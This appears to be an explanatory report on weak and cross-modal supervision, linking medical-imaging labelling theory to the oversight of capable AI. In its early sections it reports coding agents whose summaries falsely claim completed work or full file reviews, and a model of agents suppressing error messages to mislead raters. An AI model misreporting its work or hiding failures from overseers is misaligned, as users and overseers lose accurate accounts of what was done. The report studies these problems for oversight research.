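# When the supervisor sees more and when the student sees more: what cross-modal weak supervision can teach about overseeing superhuman AI

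## What can the supervisor see, and what can the student see?

Supervised machine learning trains a model on labeled examples, such as an X-ray marked "abnormal" or a piece of work with a score out of ten. The supervisor produces the labels and can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model. The student is the model trained on those labels. The two often work from different evidence. Each one's information set is everything it can observe about an example when judging it, and to "see" something here means only to have it in that set.

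Either the supervisor or the student can have more information. In medical imaging, developers often take labels from documents that the finished model will never receive, so the supervisor sees more than the model does. When people oversee very capable AI systems, the system has access to more of its own work than they do. There is already theory and practical experience on the medical kind of training, but how much of it still holds when the student sees more is a separate question. Answering it requires terms that fit both situations.

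### One case of each kind

In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020) had clinicians write short programs, or rules, that take the radiologist's report on an image and return a label. One rule returns "abnormal" whenever the report contains a word that starts with "pneumo", such as pneumonia or pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). It would also wrongly return "abnormal" for the phrase "no pneumothorax". Software weighs several such rules against one another and combines their outputs into one label, which a neural network learns to predict from the image. In use, the network gets only the image, because nobody has written the report when the image arrives. This method is called cross-modal weak supervision. It is weak because the labels are imperfect, and cross-modal because they come from one kind of data and are used to train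 a model on another.

The opposite case arises when a person gives a task to a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own over many steps) and later rates the work from the agent's closing summary. According to Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, developers rarely follow each action, so the summary often becomes the main account of what happened. In one of their cases, a user asked an agent to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added some code and reported that the tables would now exist. The tables were still missing because the agent's routine discarded every database command, and the user found out only by restarting the server. Someone rating the work from the summary alone would have had no reason to mark it down.

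Such summaries are common. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 and found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared what each agent delivered with the transcript of its actions. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unread, even though reading a single line counted as reading the file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Neither group measured how people would have scored the work, so their figures measure how often a summary is a poor basis for a rating rather than how often ratings go wrong.

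### Notation and three arrangements

Four letters cover both cases.

| | Labelling X-rays | Rating an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Y, the truth | whether the image shows an abnormality | whether the agent did the task properly |
| X, the student's input | the image | the files, outputs and actions in the agent's record |
| Z, the supervisor's input | the text of the report | the request and the summary |
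| L, the label | the rule's output | the person's rating |

The supervisor forms L from Z. The student trains on X and L. Y enters into neither step; it is what the people in charge would like the student to get right. (The image network predicts L, while the agent acts and then receives L as a reward. The letters mean the same in both.)

The supervisor sees more when Z contains everything in X plus something more. For example, a radiologist who has both the film and the patient's history might label films for a network that will get only the film. The history is privileged information, meaning that the supervisor has it during training but the student won't have it in use.

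The student sees more when X contains everything in Z plus additional information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of this arrangement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards whatever human raters prefer. The agent observes the full state of its environment, but the rater observes only part of it. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the run that looks better under that belief. In the paper's simplest example, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. A rater who sees no error cannot tell whether the agent left the system alone or hid a failed installation. The failed installation is a blind spot, meaning a fact that affects the correct label but that the supervisor cannot observe. The model assumes that the rater's observations depend only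 on the state of the environment, which would not hold if the rater saw a summary written by the agent.

Under partial overlap, each side has information that the other lacks. Real pairs of medical reports and images fit this description. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit et al., 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 chest X-ray studies, one from radiologists who looked only at the images and the other from a radiologist who read only the concluding section of the reports. In 49 studies, the report label was positive for edema, or fluid in the lungs, and the image label was negative. Earlier scans explained part of this difference. A radiologist who writes "decreased pulmonary edema" is comparing the current image with a previous one, and the current image alone does not contain that information. Another 101 studies were labeled as showing an enlarged heart from the image but not from the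 report. In intensive care, where patients are X-rayed repeatedly, radiologists do not keep mentioning an enlarged heart that has not changed.

Some of the disagreement in that comparison comes from the labelling instructions. The person labelling reports was told to leave a general condition blank after marking a more specific one, which inflates the count of disagreements on general conditions such as lung opacity. But *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) found a similar two-way pattern in a deliberately difficult set of 1,000 studies. Report readers called 239 studies normal where image readers had found something, and 194 abnormal where image readers had found nothing. The clearest example is foreign bodies and medical devices, which image readers found in 186 studies and report readers in 81, and 98% of those 81 agreed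 with the images. Nearly all of the difference came from omissions in the reports, since the reporting radiologist had little reason to mention a catheter that the ward staff already knew about.

Agents and their raters also share only some of their information. The user who restarted the server learned something that was not in the agent's record at the time, and users generally know more about what they wanted than they write down. The two one-sided arrangements, where only the supervisor or only the student sees more, are best treated as limiting cases in which the arithmetic is simple enough to follow.

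### Label noise

Label noise is any difference between L and Y, and its most important property is what the chance of an error depends on. With random noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, say 5%. With class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the true class but not on anything else the student can see. For example, a rule might miss 20% of abnormal films, with the misses spread evenly over all of them, and raise a false alarm on 2% of normal films. With input-dependent noise, the chance varies between examples of the same class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) describes the general case by the probability of L given both X and Y, and class-conditional noise by the probability of L given Y alone.

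Labels from crowd workers can contain both extremes. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) notes that random slips can occur on any example, while other errors are concentrated in the examples that people find hard. The unreported devices in the chest X-rays are also input-dependent noise, because the device is visible in the image and the label tends to be wrong where it appears. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey, also covers malicious noise, in which an adversary may alter both the example and its label.

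### Two coins

A small example helps define the remaining terms precisely. Suppose A and B are independent fair coins, each showing 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if both show 1 and 0 otherwise. One observer sees both coins and another sees only A. Each predicts Y, and the penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value.

| A | B | Y | Prediction from A and B | Prediction from A alone | Squared error from A alone |
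|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The observer of both coins is never wrong. The observer of A knows that Y is 0 whenever A is 0. When A is 1, Y is 1 half of the time, so the best prediction is 0.5. The four rows are equally likely, so the mean squared error is (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 1/8.

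The predictions in the fifth column are conditional expectations. The conditional expectation of Y given X, written E[Y | X], is the average of Y over all cases that look the same to an observer of X. No other prediction from X has a lower mean squared error. For any prediction f(X),

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − E[Y | X])²] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²].

There is no cross term because, within each group of cases that look alike, the differences between Y and its group average cancel out. The last term is zero when f(X) equals E[Y | X] and positive otherwise. For instance, an observer of A who predicts 1 whenever A is 1 has an error of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

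The first term on the right does not depend on f. It is the irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible predictor with a given information set. It is 1/8 for an observer of A and zero for an observer of both coins. The observer of A already has the best rule, so seeing more tosses would not reduce this error, but seeing B would. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same point with two classes of points that overlap on one measured feature but separate completely once a second is available. It concludes that such uncertainty is relative to the setting, not absolute.

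Extra information lowers irreducible error on average, but can raise it in particular cases. An observer who sees neither coin predicts 1/4, with an expected squared error of 3/16. Learning that A is 1 raises the expected error to 1/4, and learning that A is 0 lowers it to zero. *JUCAL* (2026) gives a real estate example, in which a sale that looks almost impossible from the basic features becomes uncertain once the observer learns that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse.

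*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that uncertainty should not be classified as reducible or irreducible without saying how it would be reduced. It distinguishes uncertainty that more samples can remove from uncertainty that only data from another source can remove. In this report, irreducible error means error that someone cannot reduce while keeping the same information set.

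### Seeing less and understanding less

A supervisor can also make mistakes when all the evidence is visible. Lang and colleagues note that a rater may miss a lie either because part of the environment is hidden or because the rater does not fully understand what is visible.

Experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a weaker judge, have used both gaps in information and gaps in ability. In some tasks, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, gave the debaters an article and withheld it from the judge. In others, including mathematics and logic, the judge had the same question as the debaters but was less able. Debate did better than the judge answering alone when the article was withheld, and gave mixed results elsewhere. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through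 Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose to rely on differences in general capability, which they rank by public benchmarks. They concede that this measure is limited, but it includes abilities such as persuasion that a hidden article leaves out.

Weak-to-strong experiments study supervisors that understand less than their students. In the standard design, from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a small language model learns a task from true labels and then labels new examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. Both models read the same text or the same chess position, so X and Z are identical.

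Treating such a supervisor as one who lacks information is therefore a further step, which replaces the small model with an imaginary competent observer who receives only the part of the text that the small model can use. With the coins, the replacement can be exact. Suppose one person sees both coins but wrongly believes that Y equals A, while another sees only A, has to guess Y, and answers with A's value. Their labels always agree, but the first person needs an explanation of the rule and the second needs to see B. With real models, nobody knows in advance how good the replacement is. A weak model may combine the evidence badly in ways that missing information wouldn't explain, and it may improve with practice on the same text, whereas the person who sees only A can't work out how B landed by thinking longer.

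Burns and colleagues also supply the usual measure of success, performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the same strong model trained on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. A PGR of 1 means the student has reached the ceiling, which may be well below perfect accuracy. The measure only makes sense if the ceiling is above the supervisor. If the supervisor sees both coins and the student sees only A, the student cannot match the supervisor even when trained on true labels, so there is no gap to recover. PGR also requires true labels for training the ceiling model and for testing. Experimenters can get these by choosing tasks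 with known answers, but not for work that no human can evaluate.

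## What does a student learn from a supervisor who sees more?

A student that sees only coin A cannot match a supervisor who sees both coins, but it can use the supervisor's labels, without access to Y, to learn the best rule based on A alone. This works when the supervisor sees everything the student sees. It can also work when what they see only partly overlaps, if the supervisor's errors are unrelated to what the student sees.

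### Averaging the labels

A student trained with squared error learns the supervisor's average label for cases that look alike to the student, if the model is flexible enough to fit every such average. To see why, suppose n training examples look the same to the student and have labels L₁ to Lₙ. The student must give them all the same prediction, c, and training chooses the c that minimizes the sum of (Lᵢ − c)². The derivative of that sum with respect to c is −2 times the sum of (Lᵢ − c), which is zero when c equals the average label. As n grows, this average approaches E[L | X], the expected label given what the student sees.

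Most classifiers train on cross-entropy instead, a penalty of −log c when the label is 1 and −log(1 − c) when it is 0. If a share s of the labels in a group are 1, the average penalty is −s log c − (1 − s) log(1 − c), which is smallest when c = s, again the average label.

How good this average is depends on the supervisor. Suppose that L is the supervisor's best estimate of Y, so that L = E[Y | Z], and that Z contains everything in X. Then

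E[L | X] = E[ E[Y | Z] | X ] = E[Y | X].

The second step uses the tower property of conditional expectations. Averaging within small groups, then averaging those results weighted by group size, gives the same number as averaging over the whole group directly. For example, a school can compute its mean mark from its class means, weighted by class size. The student therefore learns the same prediction it would have learned from true labels.

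In the coin example, a supervisor who sees both always labels correctly, and the student that sees A learns the predictions already worked out for an observer of A. The student's error stays at the irreducible 1/8 because its labels are already perfect.

The argument requires the supervisor to give probabilities rather than rounded labels. Suppose Y is 1 only 80% of the time when both inputs are 1. If the supervisor labels that case 0.8 and the others 0, the student learns to predict 0.4 when A is 1, which is correct. If the supervisor rounds 0.8 up to 1, the student learns to predict 0.5, which is too high, even though each rounded label is the best single guess for its case.

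It also requires the supervisor to see what the student sees. If the supervisor sees only B, its best estimate is 0.4 when B is 1 and 0 otherwise. The student then predicts 0.2 whatever the value of A, so it learns nothing about how A affects Y.

A rule applied to a radiologist's report is in a similar position, because the report does not contain the image. The tower argument still applies if the image adds no information about Y beyond what the report contains. In that case E[Y | Z] equals E[Y | Z, X], which is the expectation of an observer who sees both Z and X, and so sees everything the student sees. A thorough report may come close to meeting this condition, but one that leaves out a catheter does not.

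### What the extra information is good for

If a better-informed supervisor only leads the student to the same prediction as true labels would, the benefit is that the student needs fewer examples to reach it. In the 80% example, when A is 1, the true outcome has a variance of 0.24. The supervisor's estimate, which is 0.8 or 0 with equal chance, has a variance of 0.16, so the average of 200 estimates is as precise as the average of 300 true outcomes.

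*Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations that separate this benefit from the error that no supervisor can remove. Each used 200 training examples, and the student had 50 measurements of every example. In one simulation, the student's measurements were accurate but the training labels contained random errors. The supervisor saw each example's exact distance from the true line between the classes. A student trained on the ordinary labels reached 88% accuracy, while one trained on the supervisor's outputs reached 95%, close to the supervisor's 96%. The student's measurements already contained the information needed to classify the examples, and the supervisor's outputs made it easier to learn how to use it.

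In another simulation, the supervisor had clean measurements and the student had copies with random noise as large as the signal. The supervisor reached 90% accuracy. The student reached 68% with ordinary labels and 70% with the supervisor's, which was not a statistically significant difference. With that much noise, no rule based on the student's measurements can exceed 75%, a limit that follows from the angle between the noisy and the clean signal. The supervisor's knowledge of the clean measurements could not raise that limit.

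Lopez-Paz and colleagues also ran an experiment on handwritten digits, giving the supervisor images of 28 by 28 pixels and the student the same images at 7 by 7. The supervisor's outputs improved the student with both 300 and 500 training examples, but less with 500. The tower property predicts this pattern, since both kinds of label lead to the same averages with enough data.

### Errors that the student cannot predict

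Under partial overlap, the supervisor may be wrong about things the student can see, so the tower property no longer guarantees a correct result. The student can still recover E[Y | X] if the noise is class-conditional, meaning its error rates depend only on the true class.

Let g be the true probability that Y is 1 for a given input, and let h be the average label for that input. If the supervisor misses a share m of the true 1s and wrongly gives a 1 to a share a of the true 0s, then

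h = (1 − m)g + a(1 − g) = a + (1 − a − m)g.

So h is a straight-line function of g, and anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse it:

g = (h − a)/(1 − a − m).

Suppose someone flips 20% of the coin labels at random. Both error rates are then 0.2, and h = 0.2 + 0.6g. The student's fitted values are 0.5 when A is 1 and 0.2 when A is 0. Subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.5 and 0, the values true labels would have produced.

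The error rates must add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, h is the same for every input and the labels carry no information. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) makes the same assumption and shows that the correction can be made during training instead of afterwards. With 20% flips, the method replaces the usual loss on a label of 1 with 0.8 times that loss minus 0.2 times the loss on the opposite label, all divided by 0.6. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true label. Because of the division, the corrected loss varies more as the error rates rise, which weakens the performance guarantee. On one artificial dataset, the paper's methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

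Without a correction, the usual cut-off of 0.5 can be wrong. The earlier rule misses 20% of abnormal films and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal ones, so a film with a 60% chance of being abnormal has an average label of 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.6, or about 0.49. The student would call this film normal with a cut-off of 0.5, but the right cut-off is 0.41.

The order of the films does not change, because h rises whenever g rises. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) argues similarly that, for detectors that separate gamma rays from other particles, noisy labels are enough to learn the scores and only the cut-off needs separate treatment. ROC-AUC, a common measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Class-conditional noise does not change its best achievable value. A model can therefore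 have a high ROC-AUC and badly placed cut-offs, so a hospital that wants to use the scores for decisions still needs some trustworthy labels to set the cut-offs.

Distorted labels can help estimate the best performance possible with the student's information. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) considers annotators whose votes follow a distorted version of the true probability. With m votes on each of n examples, it bounds the error in estimating the best possible ROC-AUC by a quantity of order m^(−1/2) + n^(−1/3), so adding examples is not enough to make the bound small if each has only a few votes.

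### Two views of a web page

An early use of this kind of independence was co-training, a method for learning from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) used it to find course home pages on university websites. They treated the words on a page and the words in links pointing to it as two views of the page. For their theory, they assumed that either view is enough to classify the page and that, once the class is known, the words on the page don't help predict the words in the links.

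Under those assumptions, a poor guess from one view becomes a useful label for the other. Suppose 220 of 1,000 pages are course pages, and the word "handouts" appears on 100 pages, 60 of which are course pages. A rule that labels a page by this word misses 160 of the 220 course pages, or 73%, and wrongly labels 40 of the other 780, or 5%. The two error rates add up to 0.78. For a student that reads only the links, the noise is class-conditional, so the student can learn from the rule despite its many misses. Blum and Mitchell prove that the rates add up to less than 1 whenever the word makes a course page more likely.

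Their experiment started with 12 labeled pages and one classifier trained on each view. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier labeled the four pages on which its scores were most decisive and added them to a shared training set. The page-text classifier ended with an error rate of 6.2%, compared with 12.9% when trained on the 12 pages alone. The link classifier improved only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain few words. These figures are averages over five splits of a single dataset of 1,051 pages.

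Blum and Mitchell doubted the independence assumption. If it held exactly, unlabeled pages and a slight initial hint would be enough to find the classes, which seems too easy. The coins also violate the assumption, because B must be 0 when Y is 0 and A is 1.

In medical imaging, labels pass only from text to image, so neither source has to be sufficient on its own. But the correction for class-conditional noise works only if, among patients with the same true condition, a text rule's errors are independent of how the image looks.

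### From written rules to an image model

Cross-modal data programming applies these ideas in four steps. First, clinicians write the rules, which may also return no label. Dunnmon and colleagues needed an average of 14 rules per task, each about six lines of code. One radiologist in training wrote seven rules to detect bleeding on head CT scans. Some rules look for medical terms, and others use cruder clues such as report length, because short reports tend to describe normal scans. The clinicians compared the combined labels with a small hand-labeled set and revised their rules until further changes brought little improvement.

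Software then estimates each rule's accuracy, mainly from how often the rules agree with one another, and gives every report a probability of being abnormal. This probability is meant to approximate E[Y | Z], the best estimate possible from the text, but it is only as good as the estimated accuracies.

The next step, training a text model, is optional. Rules often return nothing, and a report has no useful label if none of the rules applies to it. Dunnmon and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the combined label from the full text, so that it could label those reports too. They did this only when the rules covered less than 90% of a test sample or scored below 90% ROC-AUC on it. For chest X-rays, the extra step raised the final image model's ROC-AUC by about 4 points. For head CT it made little difference, because radiologists mention bleeding in consistent words and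 the rules already caught most cases.

Finally, an image network trains on these probabilities. For a label of 0.8, the training loss is 0.8 times the loss for "abnormal" plus 0.2 times the loss for "normal". With cross-entropy, the best prediction for a group of similar images is the average of their labels, as in the earlier derivation.

Dunnmon and colleagues compared the result with image networks trained on two sets of hand labels. The large set took years of physician time to label, and the medium set was a random tenth of it.

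| Task | Examples in the large set | Rules | ROC-AUC of the image network trained on rule-based labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, normal or abnormal | 50,000 | 20 | no significant difference from the large set |
| Knee X-rays, normal or abnormal | 30,000 | 18 | several points above the large set |
| Head CT, bleeding or none | 4,000 | 7 | no significant difference from the large set |
| EEG (brain-wave recording), seizure onset or none | 30,000 | 11 | no significant difference from the medium set |

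On average, the networks trained on rule-based labels came within 1.75 points of those trained on the large sets and beat those trained on the medium sets by 10.25 points. Writing the rules took less than eight hours of clinician time per task. The shortfall on EEG was larger than the 1.75-point average, which includes the knee task, where rule-based labels did better.

The hand labels were also imperfect. A single radiologist had marked each chest or knee exam during routine work. For head CT, the large set of hand labels came from a person reading the same reports that the rules were applied to. That comparison therefore measures how well seven rules replace a human reader of the reports, not how much training would gain from labels based on the scans. The head CT test was small. Only 39 of the 340 scans with carefully checked labels showed bleeding, and each test used half of them. In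 a sample that small, finding no significant difference is weak evidence of equal performance.

Dunnmon and colleagues attribute the weaker EEG result to the difficulty of the task and to large differences between the children in the study. Their training set may also have contributed. An EEG report describes a whole recording, but the network had to classify 12-second clips. To choose positive clips, they used a small network tuned so strictly that, on their development data, it found 15% of the seizure clips and raised no false alarms. The final network therefore probably trained mostly on the seizures that were easiest to detect. This selection depends on the signal itself, so it violates the independence condition.

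In all four tasks, performance rose when the group added unlabeled scans or recordings without changing the rules. For chest X-rays, it rose at about the same rate as with additional hand labels. This helps hospitals that have large archives of images with reports. But more examples bring the network closer to E[L | X], the average rule-based label. Whether they also bring it closer to E[Y | X] depends on the errors in the rules and in the reports.

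### Errors that follow the image

The formula for class-conditional noise uses one miss rate and one false-alarm rate for all images. If these rates vary with what is visible in the image, each kind of image has a different linear map from g to h, and no single correction can undo them all.

In Olatunji and colleagues' count, for example, report readers found medical devices in only about 44% as many studies as image readers did. If the omissions were random, every clearly visible device would receive an average label of about 0.44, and a lower cut-off would solve the problem.

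Suppose instead that half of the devices are routine catheters, which reports mention 10% of the time, and half are unusual devices, which reports mention 80% of the time. The overall rate is 45%, almost the same as before. The network learns to predict 0.1 for an image that shows an unmistakable catheter, and 0.4 for an unclear image with a 50% chance of showing an unusual device. The certain device therefore ranks below the doubtful one, and dividing both predictions by 0.45 does not correct the order.

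An omission of this kind is a simulatable error, meaning that the student can predict it from its own input and so can learn to copy it. More unlabeled images would only make the network's estimate of 0.1 more precise. If the test labels also came from reports, the network would score well for repeating the error. Dunnmon and colleagues avoided this problem for chest X-rays by having two radiologists agree on labels for the test images.

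Some input-dependent errors do less damage. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) analyzes noise whose rates depend on a score that ranks inputs in the same order as their true probabilities. The noisy probabilities keep that order if the two error rates, one for each true label, add up to less than 1 for every input and meet further conditions on how they change with the score. This could describe a radiologist who makes more mistakes on borderline films, but it doesn't fit the catheters, where errors are most frequent on findings that are easy to see.

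### Working where the supervisor cannot

The student's separate information can also be an advantage. *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals* (Zhao, Li et al., 2018) trained a network to locate people's joints from radio waves, which pass through walls and reflect off the body. People cannot label these signals by eye, so the group attached a camera to the radio sensor. An existing vision system, OpenPose, located 14 points on each body in the camera image. The radio network learned to predict the same points from about three seconds of radio data, and after training it used only radio.

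Every training scene was visible to the camera. In new visible scenes, the radio network scored 62.4 for average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines ten levels of strictness about joint position. OpenPose scored 68.8. When people stood behind a wall, the radio network scored 58.1, and OpenPose could not work. To score the scenes behind a wall, Zhao and colleagues placed eight more cameras with a view of the people and labeled those images by hand.

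The averaging argument explains the result only in visible scenes, where the network learns the average camera label for each kind of radio signal. Behind a wall there are no camera labels to average, and the network succeeds because a body reflects radio waves in much the same way on either side. The group designed the network to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appeared in space or time, which helped it apply what it had learned to scenes behind walls. Anyone using such a system with a much thicker wall, or a metal one, would need a new test.

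In visible scenes, the radio network scored 93.3 under the loosest standard, compared with 77.8 for its supervisor, OpenPose. One plausible reason is that furniture hid parts of the body from the camera, and the resulting mistakes had little to do with the radio signal, so they partly averaged out in training. Under a stricter standard, OpenPose was slightly ahead, 72.6 to 70.7. The radio network was also much worse at locating wrists and ankles. Better camera labels would not fix this, because the sensor could resolve depth only to about 10 centimeters and a single moment of radio data often misses a limb that reflects the signal away from the sensor.

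Radar researchers still rely on cameras for labels, and collecting matched recordings is slow because the two devices need careful alignment. *MIMORPHEUS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the need for new recordings by training a generator that produces a matching radar echo from a body pose. Adding its artificial pairs to the training data reduced the average error in joint position by 6.8% to 11.2% for four pose estimators. The generator can also use poses from public image collections that have no radar data.

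If the artificial echoes for each pose follow the same distribution as real ones, and the mix of poses stays the same, the added pairs have the same E[L | X] as the original recordings. The student can then estimate the average camera label more precisely, but any consistent error in those labels remains. Zhang and colleagues' test would probably not expose such an error, because a vision model also supplied the poses paired with its measured echoes.

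## When does a supervisor's extra information mislead the student?

The supervisor's extra information starts to mislead the student when the student has to act on its prediction or state it as a fact. In the coin example, a student that sees A = 1 predicts 0.5 for Y, which is the best forecast it can make. Suppose it must instead announce the value of Y, and learns by copying a supervisor who sees both coins. When A = 1, it will announce "0" half the time and "1" the other half, as confidently as someone who has seen the second coin. Half of those announcements will be wrong, even though the student's probabilities are right.

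The older theory of privileged information mostly concerned predictions, for which extra information is less risky. In Vapnik and Vashist's 2009 framework, as Lopez-Paz and colleagues describe it, each training example has three parts, such as a biopsy image, an oncologist's report on it (the privileged information), and a label for whether the tissue is cancerous. Vapnik and Vashist's method drew a boundary between the two classes and used the report to estimate how far each example fell on the wrong side. With these estimates, the student can avoid shifting its boundary to fit examples it can't classify correctly. In favorable cases, its error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so 1,000 examples can reduce error as much as a million would at the slower rate.

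Lopez-Paz and colleagues' error bound also contains a term that does not shrink as n grows. It measures how far the supervisor's answers are from the closest function of the student's input, and it stays large if those answers depend on something the student cannot see. To allow for this, their method trains the student on a weighted mix of the supervisor's outputs and the true labels. A student with a poor supervisor can then rely on the true labels instead, but only if they are available.

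### The expert who never looks

Suppose a room has two identical doors. One gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of -1, and their positions change at random. Anyone may first look through a window to see which is which, but looking reduces their reward by 0.1. A supervisor who already knows which door is safe never looks, and opens it at once for a reward of 1 every time.

A student that copies this supervisor sees two identical doors and demonstrations that go left half of the time. Its best imitation is to open each door with probability 0.5, which earns 0 on average, while looking first would earn 0.9. More demonstrations won't help, because the supervisor never looks first in any of them.

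*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) names this problem the imitation gap and proves the general rule behind it. The best imitator takes each action with the supervisor's average probability of taking it across all the situations that look the same to the student. This is E[L | X] again, with actions in place of labels. So if the supervisor never takes an action in those situations, the imitator never takes it either, however useful it would be to the student.

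Their own example has N doors. The first gives a reward of 1 and opens with a fixed code, which the agent has to discover by trial and error. The others need no code. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, and the good door changes every time. The supervisor knows which door is good and always opens it. The imitator doesn't know, so it chooses at random among the N − 1 doors without a code. Its average reward is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), or about −0.67 with four doors, whereas using the code would have given it 1. Further training with rewards may not help, because the imitator first has to unlearn this habit and then find the code by chance, which is practically impossible if the code is long.

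Sometimes imitation only makes the student slow. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, the start is in the middle of a corridor and the goal is at one end. The supervisor knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only nearby squares, so by imitating the supervisor it learns to step left or right with equal probability until it sees an end. If each end is 10 squares from the start and the student sees one square ahead, this takes 81 steps on average, whereas walking steadily in either direction would take nine.

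### How much the student cannot copy

For students trained with a logarithmic loss, as language models are, information theory gives the exact size of the mismatch. Let q(L | Z) be the probability that the supervisor chooses L after seeing Z, and let p(L | X) be the student's probability. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over the supervisor's choices. Let q̄(L | X) be the supervisor's probability averaged over everything the student cannot see. Then

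log(q/p) = log(q/q̄) + log(q̄/p),

and averaging both sides gives

E[KL(q ‖ p)] = I(L; Z | X) + E[KL(q̄ ‖ p)].

The last term is zero when the student matches the average, p = q̄. The term before it, the conditional mutual information, measures how much Z would reveal about the supervisor's choice to someone who already knows X. It does not depend on p, so training the student cannot reduce it.

In the coin example, the supervisor's label is always 0 when A is 0, so the student can match it exactly. When A is 1, the label depends entirely on B, so the student gives each label a probability of 0.5 and its loss is log₂(1/0.5), or one bit. A is 1 half the time, so the unavoidable loss is half a bit on average.

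The unavoidable loss measures how far the student must differ from the supervisor, but not how much harm the difference does. In the two-door example, it is one bit. It would still be one bit if both doors led to the same prize and the supervisor chose between them by reading a notice the student couldn't see, but then choosing at random would do the student no harm.

Extra information can also reduce the part of the mismatch that the student can change. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot with a supervisor that saw later camera frames as well as the current ones. It divides the mismatch into three parts: what only the later frames reveal, what the student loses when it compresses the current images into a short summary, and the student's remaining approximation error. The student cannot reduce the first part, but the later frames can help it learn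 what to keep from the current images. On six tasks with a physical robot, with 20 trials per task, the student succeeded in 45 of 120 trials (37.5%), against 29 (24.17%) for Fast-WAM, the existing system it was built on. The student also learned directly from the demonstrated actions, so it never depended on the supervisor alone.

### Models that teach themselves with the answer in view

Since 2026, much of the work on privileged supervisors has concerned language models that teach themselves. In on-policy self-distillation, one copy of a model receives a mathematics problem and writes an attempt at it. A second copy receives the problem, a reference solution and the attempt, and at each point in the attempt it gives its own probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review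 of a field they put at more than two hundred works, Robert and Qader (2026) stress that the supervisor is better informed than the student but no stronger. The method therefore separates extra information from extra ability unusually well.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, tested where the solution makes a difference. They cut off a model's attempts at various points and let it continue with or without the solution. The model had 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. When the original attempt had ended in a wrong answer, 77% of continuations with the solution reached the right one, compared with 37% without it. When the original attempt had been correct, the figures were 99% and 95%. An unrelated solution didn't help in either case.

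The solution therefore helps the supervisor mainly on failed attempts, where the supervisor's advantage comes from something the student will not have. Most of the training was on failed attempts, since only 28% of attempts at this size reached a correct answer and 62% ran out of space before giving any answer.

Self-distillation raised average scores on three competition benchmarks by 3.05 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 for one with 4 billion and 0.14 for one with 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in larger models to supervision that the student cannot use. But the supervisor's advantage on failed attempts also fell with size, from 40 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 17 at 4 billion, so the method helped most where that advantage was largest. A likely explanation is that the reference solution supplies both the useful part of the signal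 and the part that the student cannot copy, and larger models need less of either.

The solution also accounts for only part of the difference between the two copies. At the smallest size, 55% of the divergence came from a formatting template and 29.6% from the content of the solution. The training method caps each token's contribution, which removes more than 90% of the positive divergence, so real training only loosely follows the formula for the best student.

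The scores should be read with some caution. Robert and Qader point out that AIME, one of the competitions, has only thirty questions, and that changing the random seed can shift the score by as much as fifteen points. Hossain and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging twelve attempts per question. But all three of their models are Qwen models, which can improve even when the training signal is random.

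### A perfect supervisor that teaches nothing

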